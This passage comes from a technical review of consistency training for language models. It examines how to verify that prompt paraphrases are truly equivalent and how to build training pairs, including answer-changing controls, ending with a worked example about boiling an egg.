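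*Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) tested a consistency penalty on a program that sorts users' requests by intent. The variants came from swapping, deleting or repeating words, which can easily change what a request means. With the penalty, accuracy fell from 91.56% to 90.92%, which is within the range of chance, but this doesn't show that the program still responded correctly when a missing word mattered. The graph networks also kept their accuracy on unedited inputs, while some lost about a third of their responses to attachments that changed the answer.

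## How well equivalence can be checked

In the road-building task, an exact algorithm could determine whether an edit had changed the right answer. Trainers working with prompts have no check that reliable. They can measure how similar two prompts look, ask a model or a person to compare them, try to prove them equivalent, or see whether several models answer both the same way. Each of these methods accepts some pairs that aren't equivalent.

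### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It is cheap enough to calculate for millions of pairs. But it mostly reflects topic and vocabulary, so it can stay high when one small word reverses an instruction:

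- "Delete the photos that are backed up."
- "Delete the photos that are not backed up."

A model that treated these as equivalent could destroy the only copy of someone's photos. Dropping "only" from "Ana can only work on Mondays" is just as hard to detect with the score, even though the sentence then no longer rules out other days.

Chataigner and colleagues told DeepSeek to change only prepositions, and it turned "an engineering candidate for a software company" into one "from a software company". The new wording implies that the candidate already works for a software company instead of applying to one, and human annotators rejected it. The project's automatic filter accepts any paraphrase that has an embedding similarity above 0.75 and passes grammar and fluency tests, and it would probably accept a one-word change like this.

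In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two programs that fool text classifiers by swapping words for synonyms. Both programs used embeddings to try to keep the meaning the same, but their edits often changed it, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers tightened the similarity and grammar requirements to match what human readers accepted, the programs' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

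Some pairs can differ in meaning even when the average similarity is high. *Brittlebench* reports a mean similarity of 0.962 between its original questions and versions with typos, odd spacing and similar damage. Yet a few of its edits broke up "greater than" or deleted the "of" or "to" that connected two quantities, which can leave a question with no clear answer.

Embeddings also miss some pairs that mean the same thing. Cho and colleagues used embeddings to compare models' answers. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the comparison didn't match "unknown" with another way of saying the same thing.

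### Two-way entailment

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Testing for entailment in both directions catches variants where it holds in only one, which embeddings tend to miss. Thomas and Thomas had GPT-4o reword theorems, including the theorem that any number dividing two others also divides their sum. GPT-4o wrote that a number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each". The new version entails the theorem, so a test in that direction alone would pass it. The theorem doesn't entail the new version, because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1.

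For questions and requests, a trainer has to apply the test to something else, such as the facts a prompt states or its possible answers. Even then, the test doesn't account for tone, layout or the kind of output the user wants. For example, "Explain why the Republic fell" and "List the reasons the Republic fell" assume the same facts but ask for different kinds of output.

Software that judges entailment also makes mistakes. When Cho and colleagues gave three language models an entailment task, the models' answers broke the expected relation in 17% of the tests, although some of these were false positives. In one case, GPT-4 correctly answered that a sentence didn't settle whether a man was performing, then changed its answer after a paraphrase.

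Few benchmarks test for entailment. Thomas and Thomas reviewed eight, five of which contain reworded or altered items, and found that none checked logical equivalence.

### Formal proof

For mathematical statements, a trainer can go further and use a proof checker such as Lean. Lean can prove in a single step that √x ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ √x are equivalent, because it defines a ≥ b as b ≤ a. Such a proof guarantees that the formal statements are equivalent, but someone has to translate the prompts into those statements first, and Lean can't check the translation.

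MathCheck, a published set of school mathematics problems, includes a problem in which one person is "four times as old as" another and a paraphrase that says "four times more than". Thomas and Thomas read the paraphrase as 5b, where b is the younger person's age, and used Lean to prove that 5b is not 4b. The two expressions clearly differ, but people can disagree about whether the paraphrase means 5b, since many people say "four times more" when they mean 4b.

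Translation can also lose an assumption. According to one theorem, the square of a number's absolute value equals the square of the number. The original applied only to number systems that have an order, such as the real numbers, but GPT-4o's paraphrase left out this restriction and referred only to "a number". Claude rejected the paraphrase, giving as a counterexample the imaginary number i, whose absolute value squared is 1 but whose square is −1.

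Proving equivalence is also slow for large datasets. Thomas and Thomas provide 18 Lean proofs for a dataset with 657 paraphrases, and rely on algebra software, templates and human readers for the rest.

### What to ask a judge

Model judges and human annotators can consider things that a similarity score or a proof leaves out, but their verdicts depend heavily on the question they are asked. For *perturber*, a library of 68 text edits, Tran (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B whether the original and edited texts meant the same thing. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of the instructions for scoring a text, then asked people whether pairs of versions set the same evaluation task. *Brittlebench* asked whether an edit had removed or changed anything a reader would need to reach the same correct answer.

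| Study | Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran | Do they mean the same? | Llama 3.3 70B | Yes for 74% of word-level edits |
| *Brittlebench* | Is the same correct answer still reachable? | GPT-5 | Yes for 99.8% of word-level edits |
| Subasic and colleagues | How similar are they? | Three models | 79 to 84% on average |
| Subasic and colleagues | Do they set the same evaluation task? | People | 76 out of 100 on average |

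Typos and missing words account for many of the edits in the first two rows, so the gap between 74% and 99.8% is striking. A mangled word may slightly change a question's meaning but leave its answer obvious. The two figures aren't fully comparable, though, because Tran used only six input texts and a weaker judge, and included some edits that *Brittlebench* didn't have its judge assess, such as swapping "their" for "there".

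The two studies also treat added sentences differently. Tran's judge often decided that adding a persona or an emotional opening, such as "I'm really eager to know", changed a prompt's meaning. *Brittlebench*, which considers only the correct answer, counts such additions as harmless, though someone who tells a chatbot they are anxious may want a different reply.

The 76 out of 100 is an average rating, so it doesn't mean that 76% of the pairs were equivalent. The annotators agreed well (a kappa of 0.78), which suggests they were noticing real differences. In one version of the instructions, the question is whether a response is "understandable", and in another it is whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal clause might be understandable without being easy to comprehend. Subasic and colleagues treat the versions as equivalent and blame the models when scores differ,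 but some of the difference may come from changes in meaning like this one.

Differences in meaning between the rewordings can't explain most of the models' inconsistency. When ten people scored texts using the same reworded instructions, their agreement was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters. Five language models averaged 0.40 across the rewordings.

### How reliable model judges are

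Model judges are fairly good at spotting large changes. Tran included edits that deliberately altered the content, for example by adding hidden instructions, and the judge labeled only 15% of those pairs the same, compared with 67% of the edits meant to preserve meaning. But it also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", even though "Paris" wouldn't answer a question that starts that way.

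*Brittlebench*'s pass rate of 99.8% is probably too high. GPT-5 found only five failures in 2,400 edited questions. Three experts labelled a smaller set from the same benchmarks and kinds of edit, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. If GPT-5 also passed nearly everything in that set, most of the 6% disagreement must come from edits that the experts rejected. A failure rate of around 6% would be tolerable in a benchmark that reports averages, but it would put about 6,000 bad pairs into a training set of 100,000.

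Judges have more trouble with fine distinctions. *Brittlebench* had three people and GPT-4o rate the quality of its paraphrases from 1 to 5. About 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5, so the researchers added some deliberately poor paraphrases. GPT-4o matched the rounded human average on 83% of items, but the rank correlation between its scores and people's was only 0.45. GPT-4o could therefore help a trainer discard the worst paraphrases, but not choose the best of the rest. It had also written the paraphrases, and models tend to favour their own text.

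A judge's verdict can change with the wording of its instructions. In one task from Subasic's study, the judge rates how much the content of two texts overlaps, which is close to checking equivalence. The models' average agreement on this task was 0.39 across five wordings of the instructions. When Subasic and colleagues repeated identical prompts in a separate test, agreement was 0.89.

Combining scores from several wordings of the instructions improves agreement with human scores. On that overlap task, scores from the default instructions correlated at 0.42 with human scores. The correlation rose to 0.63 when the researchers kept only cases where more than half of the wordings gave the same score. Dropping the disputed cases makes the remaining ones easier, but the correlation was still 0.61 when the researchers kept every case and averaged the scores. A trainer with more candidate pairs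 than they need can discard the disputed ones.

### How far people agree

Human judgment is the usual standard for testing the other checks, but people disagree too. Chataigner and colleagues had annotators assess 4,452 paraphrases by ChatGPT and DeepSeek. A valid paraphrase had to follow the instruction, sound natural and keep the meaning. The table shows how well two annotators agreed and what share of the paraphrases that passed the automatic filter were also accepted by people.

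| Kind of change | Kappa, ChatGPT | Kappa, DeepSeek | Filter's choices that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 88.7% |
| More formal style | 0.79 | 0.75 | 92.6% |
| African American English | 0.45 | 0.59 | 82.7% |
| Active or passive voice | 0.51 | 0.33 | 42.6% |
| Synonyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 66.6% |

Synonym substitutions produced the least agreement of any edit in the table, even though Bhagat and Hovy's annotators had accepted 95% of them as approximate paraphrases. Most of the disputes were about whether a sentence sounded natural. For example, one rewrite described a bar fight as a "skirmish" at a "drinking establishment", which is odd wording but leaves little doubt about what happened. People therefore disagreed about meaning less than the low kappa suggests.

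The filter's poor result on active and passive voice needs the same caution, because between 57% and 67% of the errors in those paraphrases were failures to follow the instruction, such as changing other words without switching the voice. A paraphrase like that could still form a sound training pair with the original. Because the project combined three requirements into one verdict, neither the kappas nor the filter's scores give an error rate for meaning alone.

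Checking equivalence also depends on the annotators' expertise. None of them specialised in African American English, and two of the three weren't native speakers of English. Even on mathematics, two annotators who checked 30 of Thomas and Thomas's items reached a kappa of only 0.47 before they settled their differences by discussion.

### False alarms in metamorphic testing

A bad pair can be detected when a model's answers break the expected relation. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests using 36 relations from their catalogue, and the answers broke the relation in 18% of them. They then checked a sample of these violations by hand, taking three for each combination of model, task and relation. Their paper reports the sample size as 937 in the introduction and 967 in the section on the check. By either count, about 60% of the sampled violations were real faults in the model.

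Faulty edits were the most common cause of the rest. A program meant to add a harmless misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a reasonable reader might not understand. Other edits were meant to change the answer but changed too little to do so. Earlier studies of language software reported false alarm rates from 0 to 57%, so these problems aren't unique to language models.

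Rerunning failed tests and keeping those that recur is a poor way to filter out false alarms caused by faulty edits. Cho and colleagues ran every failed test nine more times, and 46% of these false alarms recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. This makes sense, because if an edit has truly changed the right answer, a good model will change its answer in every run. False alarms caused by a poor comparison of the outputs recurred in all ten runs at most 11% of the time.

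A trainer who looks for the most persistent inconsistencies and trains on them would therefore collect a disproportionate number of bad pairs. The 60% figure also doesn't show how many of the original pairs were sound, because Cho and colleagues inspected only the alarms and so missed any bad edits that didn't change a model's output.

### Agreement across models

A paraphrase may be at fault if most models get it wrong after answering the original question correctly, whereas if only one model does, the problem is probably the model. Thomas and Thomas use this idea in an audit called cross-model unanimity, which costs less than $10 to run. The audit flags a paraphrase when at least six of nine models, or three of four, fail it after passing the original.

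They first applied the audit to their own theorems, which GPT-4o had paraphrased under instructions to "preserve exact logical content and truth value". Human annotators checked 15 paraphrases that reworded a logical connective such as "if" or "if and only if" and found 7 wrong. The audit had flagged all 7. The usual error, as in the theorem about sums, was turning a one-way claim into a two-way one. Models had seemed to fail 22% of these paraphrases, and removing the bad ones cut that to about 11%.

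In MathCheck, the audit flagged 4 of 129 paraphrases. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth:

| Model | Groups right, all 129 | Groups right, 125 left after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 (95.3%) | 123 (98.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 122 (94.6%) | 119 (95.2%) |
| Claude Haiku | 121 (93.8%) | 121 (96.8%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (93.0%) | 120 (96.0%) |

The counts follow from the percentages that Thomas and Thomas report. Only one group separated each model from the next, so it took little to change their order. The audit found problems worth fixing, but even before the audit, the models were too close to rank reliably.

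Thomas and Thomas also read 40 of the groups and found four other faulty paraphrases that the audit had missed, including the one about being "four times more than" someone's age. Another confusingly reworded a problem with the answer 498, using the phrase "twice the doubled weight", so that the answer on a standard reading is 998. The models kept giving the original answers, so nothing triggered the audit.

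The models may have known the original problems from training. If so, they could give the memorised answer even to a bad paraphrase, and the error would go unnoticed. Cho and colleagues suspected the same thing when models answered badly damaged inputs surprisingly well.

Thomas and Thomas tested the audit's limits with ten sets of mathematical statements, most of which included a deliberately wrong paraphrase. The audit caught all eight errors that changed whether a statement was true, and it flagged none of the correct paraphrases. It missed an error in which the original and the paraphrase were both false. For the same reason, it would miss a paraphrase that changed the meaning of a yes-or-no question but left the answer at "yes".

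### When models share a fault

Using agreement among models to define equivalence creates a circularity. If most models misread a perfectly good paraphrase, the audit blames the paraphrase.

One of the flagged MathCheck items may have been misclassified. The original problem describes an activity that takes 0.5 hours a day for seven days, and the answer is 35 (10 × 0.5 × 7). The paraphrase says 30 minutes a day, and all four models got it wrong, typically answering 2,100 (10 × 30 × 7). Thomas and Thomas classify this as a paraphrase that lost its units, but 30 minutes is half an hour. If the paraphrase still gave the 10 as an amount per hour, then 35 was the right answer and all four models failed to convert minutes to hours.

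GPT-4o gave the expected answer to three of the four flagged paraphrases, while the other models failed them. Thomas and Thomas conclude that the broken items had inflated its score, but GPT-4o may have understood some wording that the others misread. A three-to-one vote among the models is consistent with both explanations, so someone has to read the problem to tell which is right.

Models can share mistakes. In a small test with false statements, several models accepted that two sets A and B must be equal if their intersection is A. This is false when A is {1} and B is {1, 2}.

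To justify the threshold of six models out of nine, Thomas and Thomas calculate how often it would catch a bad paraphrase that each model rejects 87.5% of the time:

Σ C(9, k) × 0.875ᵏ × 0.125⁹⁻ᵏ for k = 6 to 9 ≈ 0.982

They say this holds even if the models' errors are correlated, but the formula assumes independent errors. If the models always succeeded or failed together, the audit would catch 87.5% of bad paraphrases. That figure comes from 11 bad paraphrases that the audit had flagged, so it doesn't measure how often the audit catches the kinds of error that most models overlook.

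When most of the models share a weakness, the audit can flag good paraphrases as bad. As an invented example, suppose 30 of 1,000 paraphrases are bad and the audit catches them all, but 1% of the 970 good ones hit a shared weakness. The audit then flags about 40 paraphrases, and a quarter of them are good.

Losing ten good items does little harm to a benchmark but more to invariance training, because those ten are cases where a harmless rewording makes models fail, and the training should fix such failures. A trainer who deletes every flagged pair would leave this shared weakness in place.

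The same problem affects measurement. Thomas and Thomas count how often a model that gets a theorem right gets at least one paraphrase wrong. On the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording, this rate ranged from 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 to 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. They excluded flagged paraphrases, so the count can show that one model is more fragile than another but will tend to miss fragility that all the models share.

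### Are relations easier to specify than behaviour?

Consistency training is appealing partly because a trainer doesn't have to write down the right response to every prompt. It seems easier to state how two prompts are related and let a model judge whether the relation holds. Pres and colleagues make a similar argument, writing that trainers can often enforce such relations "without reference to any external source of ground truth".

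Stating an equivalence relation is easy, but finding out whether a given pair satisfies it is difficult. GPT-4o was instructed to preserve "exact logical content and truth value", which is a clear specification of equivalence, and it still got 7 of 15 connective paraphrases wrong.

The best checks of equivalence used the ground truth that the relation was supposed to replace. Cross-model unanimity needs no separate test of equivalence, but it needs an answer key because it counts how many models get each version right. To show that the paraphrase with the doubled weight was wrong, Thomas and Thomas had to work out its answer and compare it with 498. Anyone who can do this for both prompts could train the model on the correct answers instead.

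Models can judge relations well for some edits but not others. Tran's judge approved every change of spacing or layout in the formatting family, as most readers would. Judges also reject most obvious changes of content. They are much less reliable on the small changes of meaning that embeddings also miss, and a judge may well overlook the same details as the model being trained.

The argument is strongest for open-ended requests. Nobody could list every acceptable reply to "Suggest a dish for dinner", but almost anyone can see that "What dish could I make for dinner?" is the same request. These requests also have no answer key. If a rewording changes the meaning, neither a proof nor a count of correct answers will reveal it, so the trainer has to rely on similarity scores and the judgment of models and people.

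## How to build equivalence sets for training

No check catches every bad pair, so a trainer also has to choose edits that rarely produce one. Published training methods get their variants from paraphrasing models, ready-made templates, changes to a model's internal activations, and substitutions that can't alter the answer. The researchers mostly tested whether training made models more consistent, and none of their main experiments tested edits that should change the answer.

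### How four methods choose their variants

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrase multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. Each model paraphrased the original question, so errors in one paraphrase could not carry over to the other. Choi also gave both models the options and the correct answer, and told them to change only the question. Beforehand, Choi removed questions that came with a passage, contained a blank, or had more than three sentences or fewer than ten words. Very short questions often leave something unsaid, so a small rewording can change what they ask. These and similar filters cut about 142,000 questions to 31,610.

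The next step, filtering questions by a model's answers, is riskier. Llama 3.1 8B answered all three versions of each question, with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept the 10,274 questions where the model got only one or two of the three versions right in every order. This finds questions where wording seems to matter, but it also tends to keep questions with bad paraphrases, because a paraphrase that changes the correct answer makes a model look inconsistent. If 2% of the 31,610 questions had such a paraphrase and Choi kept them all, they would make up 6% of the final set. Choi defends the quality of the paraphrases by showing that Llama's overall accuracy was similar on all three versions, but errors that rare would hardly affect an average.

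Choi then trained three small models to restate each question, paraphrase it and check that their answer stayed the same. Each pair in the table shows accuracy followed by the average standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings, both in percentage points. The standard deviations were converted from the logarithmic scale that Choi uses.

| Model | General knowledge: before | After | Mathematics: before | After |
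|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1 / 22.0 | 79.8 / 16.2 | 73.8 / 26.4 | 68.5 / 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7 / 15.8 | 73.5 / 13.8 | 34.4 / 15.1 | 40.5 / 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2 / 13.9 | 82.1 / 13.2 | 94.2 / 4.5 | 95.1 / 3.5 |

Llama seems to improve most, but Choi picked the test questions because Llama answered them inconsistently. Almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent on those questions. The other two models give a fairer estimate. Their spread fell by at most 2 points and rose in one case.

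In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) used 4 to 15 ready-made templates for each of 11 datasets and assumed that all of a dataset's templates mean the same thing. Their method needs no answer key. If more than half of the templates lead the model to the same answer, that answer becomes the target for all of them. Otherwise, the method skips the example. A second loss pulls the other templates toward those on which the model gave the majority answer most confidently.

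On Qwen 2.5 3B, agreement between templates rose by 11.6 points on average, and the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by 8.9 points. Training on the majority answer alone raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4, so the second loss added little. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. The majority answer was especially unreliable on that dataset, and the training made the model repeat it more often.

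A majority vote also can't distinguish a bad template from a hard question. Suppose nine templates ask whether a claim is true and a tenth asks whether it is false. A model that answers all ten correctly will give the opposite answer to the tenth, and the method will train it to ignore the word "false". Hejabi and colleagues did check that training hadn't made the model treat all questions alike. On four datasets, its internal representations of examples with different right answers stayed at least as far apart as before. But a model could pass this check and still ignore one word.

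Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, don't write their training paraphrases in words. For each request x with a known response y, their software looks for the largest change δ to the model's hidden states that barely affects its loss on y:

maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |L(y | x, δ) − L(y | x)| ≤ ε

The trainer then leaves δ in place and trains the model to produce y. Fu and Barez call δ a "latent continuous paraphrase", but people can't read it to see what it changed. The constraint preserves the response rather than the meaning of the prompt. If x is "Suggest a vegetarian dish for dinner" and y is a lentil stew, a δ that erases "vegetarian" could satisfy the constraint, because lentil stew is also a good answer to the shorter request. The training would then reward the model for ignoring the word "vegetarian".

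The test had 100 requests, each with ten human-checked paraphrases, and a model judge compared the responses with GPT-4's. On the worst wording of each request, Llama 3 8B's win rate rose from 1.4% to 2.0%, and Mistral 7B's rose from almost zero to 1.6%. With 100 requests, those gains are one or two requests at most. A plain consistency loss on written paraphrases did better on Llama's worst wordings, at 3.1%, but its average win rate was lower (11.6% against 15.5%). Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, but those benchmarks wouldn't show whether a model had started to ignore a word like "vegetarian".

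The placeholder edits in Yu's *Vernier* give the strongest guarantee that variants are equivalent. In one problem, the chance that a husband sets an alarm is 77%. The alarm rings 76% of the time if he sets it and 26% of the time if he doesn't. The overall chance that it rings is 0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26, or about 65%, whether the prompt uses "alarm" or "X₃".

After training, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on new problems of this kind rose from 62.5% to 86.8% with the original names and from 54.5% to 89.3% with placeholders. A model that ignored the details would be unlikely to score that high, so this is some evidence that it still responds to them. Yu also tested the parts of the method separately. Training on the right answers to both versions, with no consistency penalty, cut the gap between them from 8.0 points to 1.0. Using a consistency penalty without the placeholder versions widened the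 gap to 18.5 points. The choice of pairs therefore mattered much more than the penalty.

The guarantee holds only when the prompt contains everything needed to answer it. Yu also tested the models on e-CARE, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an everyday event. Replacing the names there lowered the untrained Qwen's accuracy from 81.5% to 58.5%. Some of this drop, which Yu treats as a gap to close, is probably justified, because nobody can judge what X₁ is likely to cause without knowing what X₁ is.

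### Fixing one property of the response

Before making variants, a trainer should write down which property of the response must stay the same. For most prompts, this should be something specific, such as the recommended dose, rather than the whole response. This choice determines which edits are safe and what the loss should compare.

For yes-or-no questions, Yu compares only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Comparing the probabilities of every possible next token would penalise a model for harmless differences, such as writing "alarm" after one prompt and "X₃" after the other. In single runs of each version, the narrow comparison left a smaller gap on e-CARE and the broad one left a smaller gap on CRASS, a set of what-if questions. Because these results are mixed, the main reason to prefer the narrow comparison is that it ignores such harmless differences.

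The property can also be a number. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines models that score how much progress a robot has made on a task. Adding a training penalty for the variance of this score across verified paraphrases of the instruction made the scores more consistent and more accurate. Averaging the scores over several paraphrases, without retraining, only partly solved the problem and required several calls to the model each time.

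Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as Inductive Bias*, fix the final answer and let the reasoning vary. They train models to answer questions about pictures, pairing each picture with a rotated copy. The reward for a response is:

r = 1[correct] + λ · 1[both answers correct and the same]

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no bonus for giving the same wrong answer twice. With λ = 0.5, Qwen2.5-VL 7B averaged 57.5% across the benchmarks, compared with 54.9% after ordinary training. When the bonus required only that the answers agree, the average was 55.2%.

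Comparing one property is harder when the response is long. If the property is a dose, for example, the trainer needs software or a model judge to find it in each response, and has to check that it does so correctly.

### Limiting each edit to questions where it is safe

Rotating a picture doesn't change the length of a line in it, but it can change which shape is at the top. Zou and colleagues therefore excluded questions containing words for position or direction, such as "left", "top", "behind", "north" and "clockwise", from the consistency bonus. These questions stayed in the training set with the ordinary reward for a correct answer. About 7,000 of the 8,082 training questions remained eligible for the bonus.

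This filter is a good example to follow for prompts because it takes little compute and anyone can inspect it. It also makes two kinds of mistake. If it matches single words, it will exclude a question about a "right triangle", even though rotation wouldn't change the answer. It will also accept "What number is on the card?", although half a turn makes a 6 look like a 9. The first mistake wastes a little data, but the second trains the model on a wrong answer, so it is better to block too many words than too few.

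A trainer can write similar lists for edits to text. The following are suggestions rather than tested filters:

| Edit | Skip prompts that contain |
|---|---|
| Reordering sentences | "then", "former", "latter", "above", numbered steps |
| Changing people's names | Famous people, or questions about spelling or initials |
| Swapping in synonyms | Quotations, legal text, or questions about rhymes or word choice |
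| Removing capitals | Code, chemical formulas, passwords |
| Removing a sentence of background | A question that refers back to it, as in "given that" |

Narrow edits need fewer exclusions. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses two such edits on school mathematics problems. One replaces the characters' names, and the other rewrites numbers, for example "60%" as "60 percent". The researchers discarded any pair in which the edit introduced an ambiguity, which left 677 pairs. Even changing a name can make a sentence ambiguous. In "Ana paid Ben before she left", "she" clearly refers to Ana, but if Ben becomes Clara, "she" could refer to either of them.

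It also helps to protect the parts of a prompt that the edit isn't meant to change. Tran edits multiple-choice questions but keeps the options and the correct answer identical, character for character. Changing commonly confused words in the question left accuracy almost the same on every model tested, but it changed about fifty of each model's answers. Because the options were the same, the edited question must have caused those changes.

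### Handling drift, one-way variants and doubtful pairs

Every variant should come directly from the original prompt, as Choi's do, because meaning drifts over a chain of rewrites. The original is also the safest version to check each variant against and to pair it with in training.

None of the four methods treats one-way variants separately. The more specific prompt's response is usually the safer target, but using it narrows the model's responses to the broader prompt.

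The trainer can limit this narrowing by mixing targets. Suppose a share w of the targets for "Suggest a dish for dinner" comes from "Suggest a vegetarian dish for dinner" and the rest are the model's ordinary responses to the broader prompt. If the model already suggests vegetarian dishes with probability p, the share of vegetarian targets rises to (1 − w)p + w, an increase of w(1 − p), which can't exceed w. If one target in ten comes from the vegetarian prompt, vegetarian suggestions should rise by at most 10 percentage points.

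A trainer can decide whether to include a doubtful pair by weighing the benefit of a good pair against the harm of a bad one. If a pair has probability q of being sound, and a good pair brings benefit b while a bad one does harm h, then including it helps on average when qb > (1 − q)h, or equivalently when q > h/(b + h). If a bad pair does nine times as much harm as a good pair does good, the trainer should include only pairs with more than a 90% chance of being sound. Nobody has measured b and h for language models, but the rule explains why a trainer with plenty of candidate pairs should be strict.

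The model's confidence in its answer is different from the chance that a pair is sound. Hejabi and colleagues skip examples with no majority answer and weight the second loss by how strongly the templates support the majority answer. Both rules depend on the model's answers, so a confident mistake on a bad template can still get full weight.

A record should also show when no valid variant exists. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how much a reward model's quality score for a response changes when surface features such as formatting or tone change. It assigns a sensitivity of zero to a response with no valid variant, the same value it gives a response whose score never changed. A later reader could mistake an untested example for a stable one, so an empty field would be clearer.

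### Adding pairs whose answers should differ

Testers of language software used both kinds of pair before invariance training became common. CheckList, a testing method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and others published in 2020, includes invariance tests and directional tests. An invariance test might change the city in a message to an airline and check that the predicted sentiment stays the same. A directional test might add an insult to the message and check that the predicted sentiment doesn't become more positive.

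Matt Gardner and others introduced contrast sets in the same year. Experts made small edits to existing test questions by hand, usually just enough to change the right answer, and models scored up to 25% lower on the edited questions. Yu also cites a 2020 study in which Divyansh Kaushik and others used pairs rewritten by people to train text classifiers to rely less on misleading cues.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on both kinds of pair. They had a language model make a response better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and trained the reward model to prefer the better version. They also attached pairs of responses to an unrelated question and trained the reward model to score them equally. For example, a right and a wrong explanation of photosynthesis should get the same score when the question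 is about tax.

The reward model turns two scores, s₁ and s₂, into a probability σ(s₁ − s₂) that the first response is better, where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. For the first kind of pair, training pushes this probability toward 1 for the better response. For the second, it pushes the probability toward 0.5, which requires equal scores. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. These pairs compare two responses rather than two prompts, so the result is only indirect evidence that the mixture would help in invariance training.

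When two variants of a prompt have different known answers, they need no special loss. The trainer includes both prompts, each with its own correct answer, and leaves the pair out of the consistency term. Without an answer key, a directional rule may be enough. For example, adding "I'm allergic to peanuts" to a request for a dinner idea shouldn't make satay more likely, so the trainer can penalise any increase in its probability without specifying which dish the model should suggest instead.

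Useful answer-changing pairs resemble the equivalent pairs used in training, since Dong and Qin found that an unrelated control can miss the damage. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) pairs "What is the official language of France?" with an equivalent question ("Which language holds official status in France?"), a close question with a different answer ("What is the national currency of France?") and a distant question about the longest river in South America. A model could tell the river question apart by its topic alone, so the currency question is a better control.

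Trainers can also match edits by size. For *Compared to What?* (2026), GPT-5.2 rewrote each paraphrase up to 50 times until it changed about as much of the text as the edit under study. Otherwise, a model could learn that small edits are harmless and large ones matter. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) points out that an edit's size doesn't determine whether it changes the meaning.

Some edits should make a question unanswerable. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tests models on versions of mathematics problems that keep the original meaning and versions that are impossible to solve. Models should give the same answer to the first kind and point out the flaw in the second. If a trainer removes a price from a word problem and still rewards the old total, the model learns to make up the missing number.

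The trainer should keep some answer-changing pairs out of training and test the model on them afterwards, because the model may have learned only the particular edits it saw.

### One prompt and ten variants

Suppose a trainer is preparing a general chatbot, and the recommended cooking time must stay fixed. The original prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?", and a good answer is about ten minutes in boiling water.

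| Variant | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| For a firm yolk, how long should I boil an egg? | Equivalent | Only the word order changes. |
| how long should i boil an egg for a firm yolk | Equivalent | No word depends on its capitals. |
| How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? Reply with a number of minutes only. | One-way | "10" answers both prompts, but a paragraph answers only the original. |
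| I've just put an egg in boiling water. How long until the yolk is firm? | One-way | A reply to the original could also give a time that starts from cold water. |
| How long should I boil an egg? | One-way, reversed | The original is the more specific prompt. A good reply here would also cover soft eggs. |
| How long should I boil an egg for a runny yolk? | Answer-changing | About six minutes is enough. |
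| I live 3,000 metres above sea level. How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? | Answer-changing | Water boils at about 90°C there, so the egg needs longer. |
| I think it's four minutes. How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? | Policy choice | The guess shouldn't change the time, but the reply should correct it. |
| I'm 75. How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? | Policy choice | The trainer decides that age shouldn't affect the time. |
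| I'm a chef. How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? | Policy choice | The time stays the same, but the trainer may want a shorter explanation. |

The altitude and age variants each add a sentence about the user. If the trainer teaches the model to ignore the user's age, the altitude prompt is a good test of whether the model now ignores all such sentences.

Whether two prompts are equivalent also depends on what the model is used for. If the model runs a kitchen timer that can display only a number, a prompt that asks for "a number of minutes only" is equivalent to the same prompt without that request, because a paragraph was never an acceptable response.
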